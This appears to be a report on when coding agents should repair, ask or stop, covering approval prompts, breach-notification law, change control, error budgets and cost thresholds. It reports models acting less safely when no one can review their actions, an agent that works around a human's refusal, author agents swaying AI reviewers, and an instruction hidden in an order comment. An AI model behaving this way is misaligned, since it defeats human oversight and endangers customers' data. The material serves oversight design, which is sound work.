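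Besides asking the right number of questions, an agent has to choose the right ones. *CONTRA* (2026) describes coding agents that ask about things the requirements already answer, while methods that leave the choice to the model often miss necessary questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

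### Whether models act, ask or refuse

When a request looks risky, an agent has options other than asking a human. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded agent runs at a critical moment and had 20 models choose the next step in 1,249 situations. They sorted the responses into six types: carrying out the request, asking for missing information, asking for confirmation, gathering more data, proposing an alternative and refusing. In one example, an agent switching off devices in a home has to notice that the list includes the refrigerator and a security camera.

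In some situations the agent could do what the user wanted without causing the harm in question, but in others it had to ask, propose something else or refuse.

| Unsafe actions | A safe way to do the task exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5% to 7% | 27% to 40% |
| Other general open models | 12% to 22% | 58% to 83% |

Frontier models rarely refused when there was a safe way to carry out the request, so their low rates of unsafe actions did not come from refusing everything. When there was no safe way, they most often proposed an alternative, in 27% to 31% of cases, while the open models more often carried out the request. Refusals were always safe, and alternatives usually were. Most of the frontier models' unsafe actions came from carrying out the request or gathering more data.

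Models also acted less safely when nobody could review their actions first. The researchers took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them (52.3%). When the researchers instead made the action affect more people or things, 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) became unsafe. This is a concern for agents that work overnight, which have the least supervision and may also be the least cautious.

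An authorised action can still be harmful. In one of these cases, some models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it when the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available. The approval arguably brought the sharing within scope, but the customers faced the same risk.

Shang and colleagues looked only at the next step, so a model might have corrected itself later. Three AI judges decided what counted as unsafe, and in a validation sample a larger panel of judges agreed with people about 79% of the time. The frontier models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are several releases old. The gap between the two kinds of situation is more likely to last than the exact rates, since it appeared in all 20 models.

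### What a usable question contains

Many approval prompts give people too little to decide with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask only whether to allow "this action", while most show the raw command on a single line. A usable question names the target, the effect, the way back and the alternative. If the garden shop's agent wanted to restore the delivery notes, it could ask the developer to approve `psql -f restore_notes.sql`, or it could provide the following:

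| Part | What the agent could tell the developer |
|---|---|
| Target | The delivery notes of 1,240 customers in the live database |
| Effect | Copies the old notes from last night's backup into entries that are now empty, and leaves newer notes alone |
| Way back | The agent records each entry it fills and can empty it again if nobody has changed it since |
| Alternative | Leave the notes empty and let customers type them in again, which risks some misplaced parcels |

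The target matters most for scope, because the developer may know of an unwritten restriction. The number of customers gives the developer a quick check, since if the shop has only 900 customers, a larger number means something is wrong. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. Showing an alternative makes it easier to say no, since a developer who sees only one option may approve it just to get the work moving.

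The agent should not be the only source of this information. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness (2026)*, a guide to designing the program around the model, points out that the model can write a calm explanation for a dangerous command. It recommends that the program show its own warning first, in a separate row. For the delivery notes, the warning might be that the script writes to the live database. The guide also says that the program must never answer a question automatically while it is running, so the agent does not have permission if the developer is away and hasn't answered.

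Refusals need to be handled as carefully as approvals. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The person could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. The prompt could let developers refuse either the particular command or any attempt to reach the same result. If a developer rejects a script because it contains a mistake, the agent can write a better one. If the developer does not want the agent to touch live data, it should stop trying.

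An approval covers only what the person agreed to. Permission to restore the notes does not cover the next change to the database, and someone who quickly approves ten requests in a row may be acting more from tiredness than trust. The person must also have the authority to agree. The developer looks after the shop's database and can approve the restoration, but the shop's owner may have to decide whether to have the log company delete its entries, since the shop may still need them as a record.

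## Compliance breaches and the duties they trigger

A compliance breach is a violation of a law, a contract or an organisation's own rules. A coding agent can commit one without damaging anything. The garden shop's logging line may have broken data-protection law, even though the website worked normally throughout the leak and nobody complained. The shop may therefore need the log company's entries as a record.

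A damage scale fits such errors poorly. The logging line scored 4, but the shop can't tell from that score whether it has to inform an authority, how soon, or what it has to record. Fixing the code may not end the shop's duties either, because some arise from the event itself. The same can be true of contracts and internal rules. A business customer's contract might require the shop to report any leak within 24 hours, and a company might forbid developers to copy live customer data to their laptops even if nobody else ever sees it.

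The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Examples from the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) show how far visible damage and legal duty can diverge:

| Event | Visible damage | Must the organisation notify the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a USB key holding an encrypted backup | A break-in and a missing key | No, if the encryption is strong, its key is safe and another copy exists |
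| A power cut keeps a call centre from opening customer records for a few minutes | Customers get no service | No, but it must record the event |
| A bank customer receives someone else's monthly statement | None | Yes |
| A marketing email shows every recipient the others' addresses | None | Depends on how many people and how sensitive the list is |

### What counts as a personal data breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition includes accidents and incidents that start inside the organisation.

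The garden shop may therefore have had two breaches. The logging line disclosed customers' details, and the migration lost their delivery notes, some of which also name neighbours. The EDPB counts accidental deletion as a loss of availability, and even a temporary loss as a breach. Restoring the notes from the backup would limit the harm, but the loss could still be a breach. A developer would probably recognise the disclosure as a privacy problem but treat the lost notes as an ordinary bug.

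### Who has to be told, and how soon

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the shop is the controller and the log company is probably a processor. A controller must notify its national authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, the controller must also tell the people affected. It must record the facts, effects and remedial action for every breach, including those it need not report. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

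The exception for low risk may well cover the delivery notes, since a few hours without them is unlikely to harm anyone. The log entries are harder to judge. According to the EDPB, disclosing a name and address does not usually cause substantial damage, but context can change that. A list of people who receive regular deliveries is fairly harmless, while a list of people who have paused theirs for a holiday would help a burglar. The shop's log would be closer to the holiday list if some orders contained remarks such as "away until the 20th".

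Whether an organisation must notify also depends on who received the data. If it sent the data by mistake to a supplier it knows and trusts, it may reasonably expect the supplier to delete the data when asked, and so may not need to notify. To judge this, the shop would have to know what its contract with the log company says, who can search the entries and whether anyone has, none of which an agent can find in the code. If the shop is still in doubt, the EDPB advises it to notify.

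The 72 hours start when the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly before then. If the agent finds the logging line at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the developer confirms at 10 that the log company received real orders, the shop has until 10 a.m. on Friday to send a notification. The notification can be incomplete, and the shop can add details later.

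If the agent had deleted the line and told nobody, the shop's claim that it never became aware of the breach would be a weak defence. Under the GDPR, organisations should have measures for establishing promptly whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB warns that failing to act on an alert in time may count as a failure to notify. The EDPB's guidelines mention software that analyses logs and raises alerts, but not coding agents, so it is unsettled whether an agent's discovery alone starts the notification period.

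The EU may relax these rules. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes the European Commission's 2025 proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when the risk is high. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position also includes the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still apply.

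### How Meta fixed an error and was still fined

The garden shop's logging line resembles a real case at Meta, the owner of Facebook, which had been writing some users' passwords into its internal logs in readable form. According to *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the company identified instances on 7 and 31 January 2019 and informed the commission on 21 March, 73 days after the first date and 49 after the second.

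The Irish Times' *Facebook owner Meta fined €91m by Irish Data Protection Commission* (2024) quotes Meta as saying that it had fixed the error immediately and had no evidence that anyone had abused the passwords. No outside party had received them. But the commission found that each instance was a personal data breach, and that Meta had failed to document the breaches or to notify the commission of them without undue delay. It also found Meta's security measures inadequate, so the €91 million fine cannot be attributed to the late report alone.

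Meta's error might have received the lowest score on a scale of visible damage. The garden shop's error is worse in one respect, because the shop's data left the company, although passwords are more dangerous in the wrong hands than most home addresses.

### How numerical thresholds decide a class

The GDPR leaves the assessment of risk to judgment, while the EU's rules for finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), rely more on numbers. Under DORA, Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 defines when a technology incident at a bank, insurer or payment firm is "major". The incident must affect critical services and either cross the thresholds for at least two of six criteria or involve malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses.

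In an invented example, an agent installs a faulty setting at a payment firm, and card payments fail for two and a half hours:

| Criterion | Threshold (simplified) | The payment failure | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 | 30,000 of 250,000 clients (12%) | Yes |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime for a critical service | 2.5 hours of downtime | Yes |
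| Geography | Two or more member states | One | No |
| Data losses | Harm to business objectives or legal compliance | None | No |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints | Neither | No |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | €40,000 | No |

The incident is major, and the firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying it and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the agent had restored the old setting after 90 minutes, the incident would have crossed only the first threshold and would not have been major. A fast repair can change an incident's legal class as well as reduce the damage, which is a good reason to let agents restore services quickly.

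Thresholds make classification more consistent, and a program could apply them automatically if it had the inputs. But the number of affected clients may be uncertain for hours, and the cost for weeks. An agent that cleared failed payments from a queue while repairing the service could also remove the data the firm needs to count them.

One incident can fall under several regulatory regimes at once. Chatzitheodorou writes in *Four clocks, one incident* that since 11 September 2026, an incident involving software used around medical devices may start four EU notification deadlines. She considers timing the smaller problem, because authorities may treat the first filing as the factual record and check every later statement against it. An agent could draft the filing, but someone should verify it before it is filed, since an agent's diagnosis can be wrong.

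### Who approves a change

Many organisations have change control, a set of rules for approving changes to live systems. ITIL, a widely used collection of practices for running IT services, distinguishes three kinds of change:

- **Standard changes** are routine and low-risk. Someone approves the type in advance, and staff can then make each change without asking again.
- **Normal changes** need individual assessment and approval.
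- **Emergency changes** can't wait for the usual process. They get a faster approval, often from a small group on call, and staff may complete part of the documentation afterwards.

Automatic repairs fit best as standard changes. The garden shop could approve "reformat TypeScript files with the project's formatter" once, and the agent could do it every day. The approval would have to include conditions as well as a type of change, because "fix log statements" would cover adding another leak as well as removing the existing one. Emergency changes need a factual definition, such as "customers cannot pay" or "personal data is leaving the company", because an agent that could declare its own emergencies could avoid normal approval at any time.

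Change control often includes separation of duties, so the author of a change cannot also approve it. This protects against mistakes and fraud. A developer who could approve their own code could redirect customers' payments to their own account without anyone else reviewing the change.

### Can an AI reviewer satisfy the rule?

Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), writing for the web company Vercel in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, not specifically manual review by a colleague. In their view, a person or an automated system must authorise, document, test and approve changes consistently enough for an auditor to check. They report that 52% of approvals under the old system of mandatory human review had no documentation, whereas the AI now writes a reasoned risk assessment for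 every pull request.

Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a scheme under which outside accountants examine a company's controls. This is the company's own account, and one of the three authors runs its compliance programme. The SOC 2 criteria give the argument some support, because they call for organisations to authorise, document, test and approve changes without requiring that a colleague read the code.

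The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter. Where an organisation reviews code manually, version 4.0 requires that the reviewers be individuals other than the author and that management approve the code before release. An AI reviewer hardly counts as an "individual", and it certainly isn't management. Whether an AI review is enough therefore depends on whether the framework only prescribes a process or also specifies who must carry it out.

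Even where the wording allows an AI reviewer, the author agent and the reviewer may be separate in name only. A model that reviews its own code may repeat its original mistake, and an author agent that can edit the reviewer's instructions can influence the review. The shop could use different models, give them separate credentials and store the reviewer's instructions where the author agent cannot change them. The reviewer still would not be accountable, so a named person would have to answer for the types of change it may approve.

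The US banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. Hsu and colleagues note that no published standard specifies how to describe what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. They propose that an agent's certification should lapse when its model, tools or credentials change significantly. They would also treat a claim of human approval as false if the approval logs show that people accept requests by reflex. Many human reviewers would have trouble passing that test, including those who approved Vercel's changes without comment.

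### The case against silent repair

Compliance breaches seem to call for a simple rule that an agent must never repair one without telling someone, partly because a repair can destroy evidence. The EDPB gives the example of a web-hosting company that finds a fault in its login code which lets users open each other's accounts. The company must inform the clients whose websites it hosts, and whether those clients must notify an authority depends partly on whether anyone used the fault. An agent could correct the code in a minute, but if it reset the server or cleared old logs in the process, it might erase the access logs, which are the only way to find out whether anyone did.

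For its own breach, the garden shop would need to establish several facts, and a careless cleanup could remove the evidence for each:

| What the shop needs to know | Where the evidence is | What could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| When the leak began and why | The project's Git history | Rewriting the history to remove the faulty commit |
| Whose data leaked | The log company's entries | Deleting them before anyone makes a list |
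| Who could have read it | The log company's access records | Closing the account |
| What the agent did about it | The agent's session record | Automatic deletion after a set period |

Staying silent also means that a responsible person learns of the breach later. The EDPB recommends that organisations send information about all security events to someone responsible for establishing whether a breach has occurred and assessing the risk. A "remove debug logging" line in a diff does not do that, and a busy reviewer could approve it without realising that the logging had ever run on real orders.

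Removing the logging line does not fulfill any duty to report the breach. It may even make that duty harder to discover, because the line will no longer be there for a colleague to notice.

The objection to waiting is that it prolongs the exposure, and preserving evidence of a leak is a bad reason to let it continue. If the shop takes 20 orders an hour and the developer is in a meeting for three hours, 60 more customers' details go to the log company.

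### Containing the breach without closing it

The conflict largely disappears once containment is separated from repair. Containment stops the harm from growing while preserving what people need to investigate. The EDPB advises controllers to contain a breach at the same time as they assess it, and to document it as it develops, so nothing in its guidance requires an agent to watch a leak and do nothing. The shop could divide the work like this:

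| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Remove the logging line from the live system, keeping the old version in Git | The agent, with advance permission |
| List the affected order numbers and the times of the first and last entries | The agent |
| Alert the developer and the owner | The agent, immediately |
| Have the log company restrict access to the entries | The developer |
| Have the log company delete the entries | The owner, after the shop has saved what it needs |
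| Decide whether to notify the authority or the customers | The owner, with legal advice if necessary |
| Declare the incident closed | The owner |

The list should contain order numbers, not addresses, so that the agent doesn't create another copy of the data it is trying to protect. The owner should decide quickly whether to delete the entries, because customers' safety matters more than keeping the shop's records for longer than the investigation needs. Disclosure can't be undone, but fewer people will read the entries if they exist for two days instead of two months.

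The owner could also let an agent submit the notification. The GDPR allows a processor to notify on a controller's behalf if the controller has authorised it, but the controller remains legally responsible. The shop would likewise remain responsible for the notification's contents if an agent submitted it.

Shutting down a system to contain a leak can cause another breach by making data unavailable. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital, where even temporarily losing access to patients' records can lead to cancelled operations and put lives at risk. An agent's advance permission should therefore cover specific steps, such as switching off one log line or revoking one leaked password, rather than whatever it considers necessary to contain the problem.

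A rule against all silent repair might be excessive for small breaches. If a company requires a copyright notice at the top of every file and an agent forgot one, the agent can add it and mention it in the pull request, because no authority needs to be told and the repair removes no evidence. The GDPR similarly requires organisations to record every personal data breach but to report only some of them. An agent could likewise record every compliance breach it finds and interrupt a person only when the breach might involve personal data, a duty to report or evidence that the repair would remove.

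## Tolerance levels and the choice between repairing, asking and stopping

An agent that makes thousands of repairs will get some wrong, even if it has permission for every one. The organisation using it needs to set a tolerance level, the rate of errors it accepts, for each class of error. It also needs a rule for when the agent should make a repair alone, ask a human first, or stop.

### Critical, major and minor defects

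Factories had to set tolerance levels long before software companies did. Someone who buys 10,000 bolts can't test them all, so they test some of them and then accept or reject the whole batch. This is acceptance sampling. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), better known as MIL-STD-105E, has three classes of defect:

- A critical defect is likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job.
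- A major defect is likely to make the product fail or to reduce its usefulness considerably.
- A minor defect has little effect on use.

The buyer can set a separate acceptable quality level (AQL) for each class of defect. The AQL is the highest average defect rate that still counts as satisfactory. One manufacturer's inspection standard, in ManualsLib's *Classification of Defectives*, sets an AQL of 0.65% for major defects under normal sampling and a higher one for minor defects. A single critical defect is enough to reject the batch, and the manufacturer must hold further shipments until a responsible person decides what to do.

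An AQL doesn't give the supplier a right to deliver defective items. Similarly, a shop that tolerates bad formatting in 2% of its agent's repairs should still correct a badly formatted file when someone finds one.

Suppose the garden shop's agent makes 1,000 formatting repairs a month. The developer checks 50 at random and lets the agent continue unaided if no more than two are wrong. An agent that gets 2% of its repairs wrong passes this check about 92% of the time, but one that gets 10% wrong still passes about 11% of the time. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes the same conflict between producers, who want buyers to accept good batches, and consumers, who want protection from bad ones. A larger sample helps both sides but takes more of the developer's time.

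MIL-STD-105E also adjusts the amount of inspection to the supplier's record. Inspectors switch to stricter inspection if they reject two of any five or fewer consecutive batches, and return to normal inspection after five good batches in a row. If they reject five batches under stricter inspection, they stop accepting batches until the supplier has corrected the problem. Each class of defect has its own record, so good results on minor defects do not relax the checks for major ones. An organisation could use the same scheme to widen or withdraw an agent's permission to make each class of repair.

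The US military cancelled the standard in 1995, but Cook notes on his mathematics blog that it continues in civilian standards such as ISO 2859-1. The military standard was never meant for very rare defects, and its lowest AQL is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

### Error budgets

Software companies have a similar tool, the error budget, for services that run continuously. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable online services, describes it as the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. A service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully has a budget of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests. Developers can release new versions while budget remains. If they use it up, they pause releases and work on reliability.

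An agent's repairs could have an error budget too. If the garden shop's agent makes 400 automatic repairs of one class each month and the shop tolerates a 2% error rate, the budget is eight bad repairs. After a ninth bad repair, the agent would have to ask before making more repairs of that class.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) exempts security fixes and top-priority problems from the pause. An agent needs a similar exemption, or it could use up its budget on bad formatting and then be unable to stop a leak. The policy also requires a team to investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. If errors went uncounted because they were miscategorized, the team must treat the target as missed and work on reliability.

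A single budget for all errors would be misleading. Google gives the example of a contacts app that either fails to load some profile pictures or shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Both faults could produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider shutting down the whole service for the second.

Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of preventing them can help set the error budget for ordinary faults. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and could raise its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth about $900, so the company should make it only if it costs less than that. If each of the garden shop's bad repairs costs €20 to put right, cutting the error rate on 400 repairs a month from 2% to 1% saves €80 a month, so an extra check costing €200 a month would not be worthwhile for this class of fault.

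### What zero tolerance can mean

For the most serious errors, an organisation may want a tolerance level of zero. But no number of clean repairs can prove that an agent's error rate is zero. If each repair has the same chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean repairs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

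(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean repairs in a row | Highest error rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 300,000 | About 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The last row is a realistic target in some fields. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets the acceptable chance that an agent damages an existing service at about 1 in 100,000. An agent that made 20 repairs a day would have to work for 41 years without a mistake to demonstrate this, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then. Demonstrating a 1% error rate takes 299 trials without a mistake, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and a test suite can easily supply that many.

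Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for it. Likewise, 10,000 agent repairs with no observed problems are weak evidence against leaks if nobody checked the logs for personal data.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the formula to decide when an agent may run a class of commands without approval. They propose 29 clean runs in a row for documentation and tests (a 10% tolerance), 59 for ordinary shell commands (5%), and 149 for business logic and software dependencies (2%). They criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. An agent that got a quarter of its runs wrong would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a mistake, so ten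 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate that high. This doesn't mean that the next run has a 25.9% chance of failing.

In Taneja and Weber's system, a single rejection resets the count of clean runs to zero. They calculate that an agent would need 392 approvals on average to get 59 clean runs in a row, which could cause the fatigue they want to avoid. However, this assumes the agent fails 5% of the time, right at the limit. An agent that fails 1% of the time would need only about 81.

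Even a long clean record has weaknesses as evidence:

- It comes from runs that a human reviewed, while the organisation wants to know how the agent behaves without review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to close this gap using the record alone.
- A low error rate still adds up. At 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions lead to five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.
- Some agents pass by luck. If 100 separate permissions each depend on a 95% test, up to about five could go to agents that don't deserve them.

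Zero tolerance therefore makes more sense as a rule about responses than as a measured rate. It can mean that every such error leads to a stop and an investigation, as with the manufacturer's critical defects. It can also mean that the agent may never act alone, however good its record. Taneja and Weber apply this rule to 13 of their 33 classes, including destructive commands, access to credentials and deployment.

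### The cost of acting, asking and stopping

Tolerance levels apply to many repairs, but the agent also has to choose what to do about each one. Suppose it has found an error and is authorised to repair it. Four quantities matter:

- *x* is the repair risk, or the expected loss if the agent acts alone.
- *c* is the cost of asking a human.
- *k* is the share of bad repairs that the human catches.
- *d* is the cost of stopping and handing over the problem, assuming that this prevents any further loss.

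The expected cost of each response is then:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Automatic repair | *x* |
| Confirmation | *c* + (1 − *k*)*x* |
| Forced stop | *d* |

Asking adds a loss of *c* every time, and the human still misses a share 1 − *k* of the bad repairs. Asking therefore leads to a smaller loss than acting when *c* + (1 − *k*)*x* < *x*, which means *x* > *c*/*k*. Stopping leads to a smaller loss than asking when *d* < *c* + (1 − *k*)*x*, which means *x* > (*d* − *c*)/(1 − *k*).

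Say a question costs the garden shop €5 of the developer's time, the developer catches 80% of bad repairs, and a forced stop costs €100. The agent should act alone if the repair risk is below €6.25, ask if it is between €6.25 and €475, and stop if it is higher.

If fatigue reduces the developer's catch rate to 30%, the thresholds become about €17 and €136, so the agent should ask about fewer repairs at both ends of the range. A less careful reviewer leads to more automatic repairs because the shop still pays €5 per question but gets less protection for it. If the developer caught fewer than 5% of bad repairs, asking would never be the cheapest option, and the agent should act alone up to €100 and stop above that.

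The catch rate is hard to know because people approve some kinds of action far more carelessly than others. The model also leaves out good repairs that the human wrongly rejects.

Its assumption about stopping is a bigger problem, because many errors keep doing damage while the agent waits. If the shop's checkout is down, the outage costs €200 an hour, and the developer takes an hour to answer, then asking costs €205 instead of €5, and the threshold for asking rises from €6.25 to about €256. The agent should therefore restore the previous version without asking in many cases where it would normally ask.

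### Applying the rule to the web shop

The following table applies the rule to the first four errors in the garden shop, using invented figures. Errors 3 and 4 each have two possible repairs. The last two columns show the best response when the developer catches 80% of bad repairs and when the developer catches 30%.

| Repair | Chance of going wrong | Loss if it does | Repair risk | 80% caught | 30% caught |
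|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reformat the address form | 1 in 1,000 | €20 | €0.02 | Act | Act |
| 2. Delete the unused import | 1 in 100 | €300 | €3 | Act | Act |
| 3a. Correct the rounding code | 1 in 50 | €500 | €10 | Ask | Act |
| 3b. Reissue the overnight invoices | 1 in 10 | €2,000 | €200 | Ask | Stop |
| 4a. Copy the delivery notes from a backup | 1 in 20 | €1,000 | €50 | Ask | Ask |
| 4b. Restore the whole database | Certain | €1,200 | €1,200 | Stop | Stop |

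Restoring the database is certain to erase recent orders, so the agent should look for a safer repair, such as 4a, before it stops.

The accuracy of the estimates matters most near a threshold. The repair risk for reformatting would have to be more than 300 times higher before the agent should ask, so a rough guess is good enough. For the import, the risk would only have to double. The shop could take a few minutes to find out what the library does when it loads, which would answer the question for all similar imports.

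These answers apply only to repairs the agent is authorised to make. Under the shop's scope statement, the agent would need permission for 3b, 4a and 4b even if the repair risk were one cent.

The cost model covers just part of the fifth error, the logging line. Deleting the line has a repair risk of only 10 cents, so the agent should do it at once if it has advance permission. But the shop may also have to notify an authority, and it must decide that by what the law requires, not by comparing costs. If it treated a fine as just another expense, it could conclude that concealing the leak was cheaper whenever discovery seemed unlikely. So the agent contains the leak, alerts the owner and leaves the rest to people.

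### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of asking only in a middle range predates coding agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

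Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value from 0 to 1. For example, the values could be:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected value of acting is *p*. The expected value of asking is 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), and the expected value of doing nothing is 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). With these values, LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below about 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 86%, and act if it is above 86%.

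The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so LookOut should act at a lower probability.

Horvitz's thresholds concern uncertainty about what the user wants, while those in the cost model concern the expected loss. A coding agent has to consider both, because a repair can work and still be unwanted. For example, the agent might be certain it can change how the shop rounds tax but not know that the accountant asked for the current method.

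LookOut could safely do nothing because users could still open the calendar themselves, but a coding agent that does nothing leaves the error in place, perhaps without anyone knowing about it. So the agent should at least report what it found.

### Mixed, unknown and chained actions

Nobody can estimate the repair risk of each action an agent takes, so organisations assign actions to classes in advance. They also need rules for actions that don't clearly fit one class.

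If an action has several effects, the worst one should determine its class. Under MIL-STD-105E, an item with one critical defect and ten minor ones counts as critical. Taneja and Weber's system classifies commands the same way, so a command that edits a help page and reads a password file belongs in the class for passwords. Averaging the effects would understate the severity of errors like the garden shop's migration, which did several harmless things but also dropped a column of customer data.

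Unknown actions should go into a more cautious class than ordinary ones. In Taneja and Weber's system, a command that matches no known pattern counts as an ordinary shell command. Every command therefore gets a class, but an agent can eventually earn permission to run ordinary shell commands without approval, which could then include unfamiliar dangerous ones. Waghmare and Sufi's default is safer because it requires approval for anything unclassified.

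A chain of commands should count as one action. An agent could download a script, make it executable and then run it. Each command looks routine, but together they run unknown code from the internet. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their system can't detect this because it checks one command at a time.

Small risks also add up. Suppose the garden shop's agent wants to make 20 similar repairs, each with a repair risk of €5. Judged separately, each repair falls below the €6.25 threshold, so the agent would make all 20 without asking, at a total expected loss of €100. If the developer can review the whole batch for €5 and still catch 80% of bad repairs, asking once reduces the expected cost to €25.

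### Five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow

In July 2026, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposed five criteria for deciding how independently AI should act when it writes, defends and tests software. The last column below relates them to the cost model:

| Criterion | Meaning | Effect in the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm a wrong action would do | Raises the loss |
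| Reversibility | Whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action | Lowers the loss |
| Time-criticality | Whether a decision is needed before a competent person could review the action | Makes asking and stopping more expensive |
| Verifiability | Whether an independent check exists for the property that matters | Lowers the chance of an unnoticed mistake |
| Adversarial exposure | Whether an attacker could influence the action's inputs, or the action changes the AI or its safeguards | Makes past error rates unreliable |

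The last criterion matters because the 3/*n* formula holds only if future repairs resemble past ones, and an attacker can create a case the agent has never seen. An agent with 10,000 error-free repairs could still fail the first time someone hides a malicious instruction in an order comment.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion and uses all five to set the highest level of autonomy for each action:

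- **Full autonomy** requires an action that is easy to undo, does little harm, has an independent check and is not exposed to attackers. An example is fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to find faults, in an isolated environment.
- **Autonomy within set limits** suits urgent actions that are either reversible or easy to verify. An AI could release a tested patch to a small group of users, for example, if the system can restore the old version automatically.
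- **Approval of each action** is necessary if the action could do serious harm or is hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review. This includes merging code that controls logins.
- **Advice only** is appropriate if there is no good independent check and the action is either high-stakes or exposed to attackers.

Some decisions always stay with people, including changing the requirements or the agent's limits and closing an incident. For decisions too urgent for individual approval, Ghanem recommends that an accountable person define in advance what the AI may do. The garden shop's advance permission to remove a leaking log line is an example.

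An independent check must also be likely to catch the mistakes this agent makes. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses the agent's own faults with how often it misses faults from other sources. If an AI reviewer misses 30% of the agent's faults and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the two AIs tend to miss the same mistakes. A ratio of 1 would suggest that they fail independently. For the garden shop, a high ratio would mean that the reviewer's catch rate on general tests overstates *k*.

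Ghanem proposes the framework but reports no experiment on it. Each organisation must decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two companies could apply the same criteria and reach different answers. Some actions also fit two levels. For example, an action that could do serious harm but is easy to undo, easy to verify and safe from attackers fails only one condition for full autonomy, so it qualifies for autonomy within set limits. If there is time to review it, it also meets the conditions for individual approval. An organisation would need a rule for these cases, such as always choosing the stricter level.

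### Can every loss have a price?

The cost model requires a price for each possible loss, but some losses seem impossible to price. Google acknowledges that loss of trust and damage to a company's reputation are very hard to measure. The harm to a customer when a stranger learns their home address is even harder to price.

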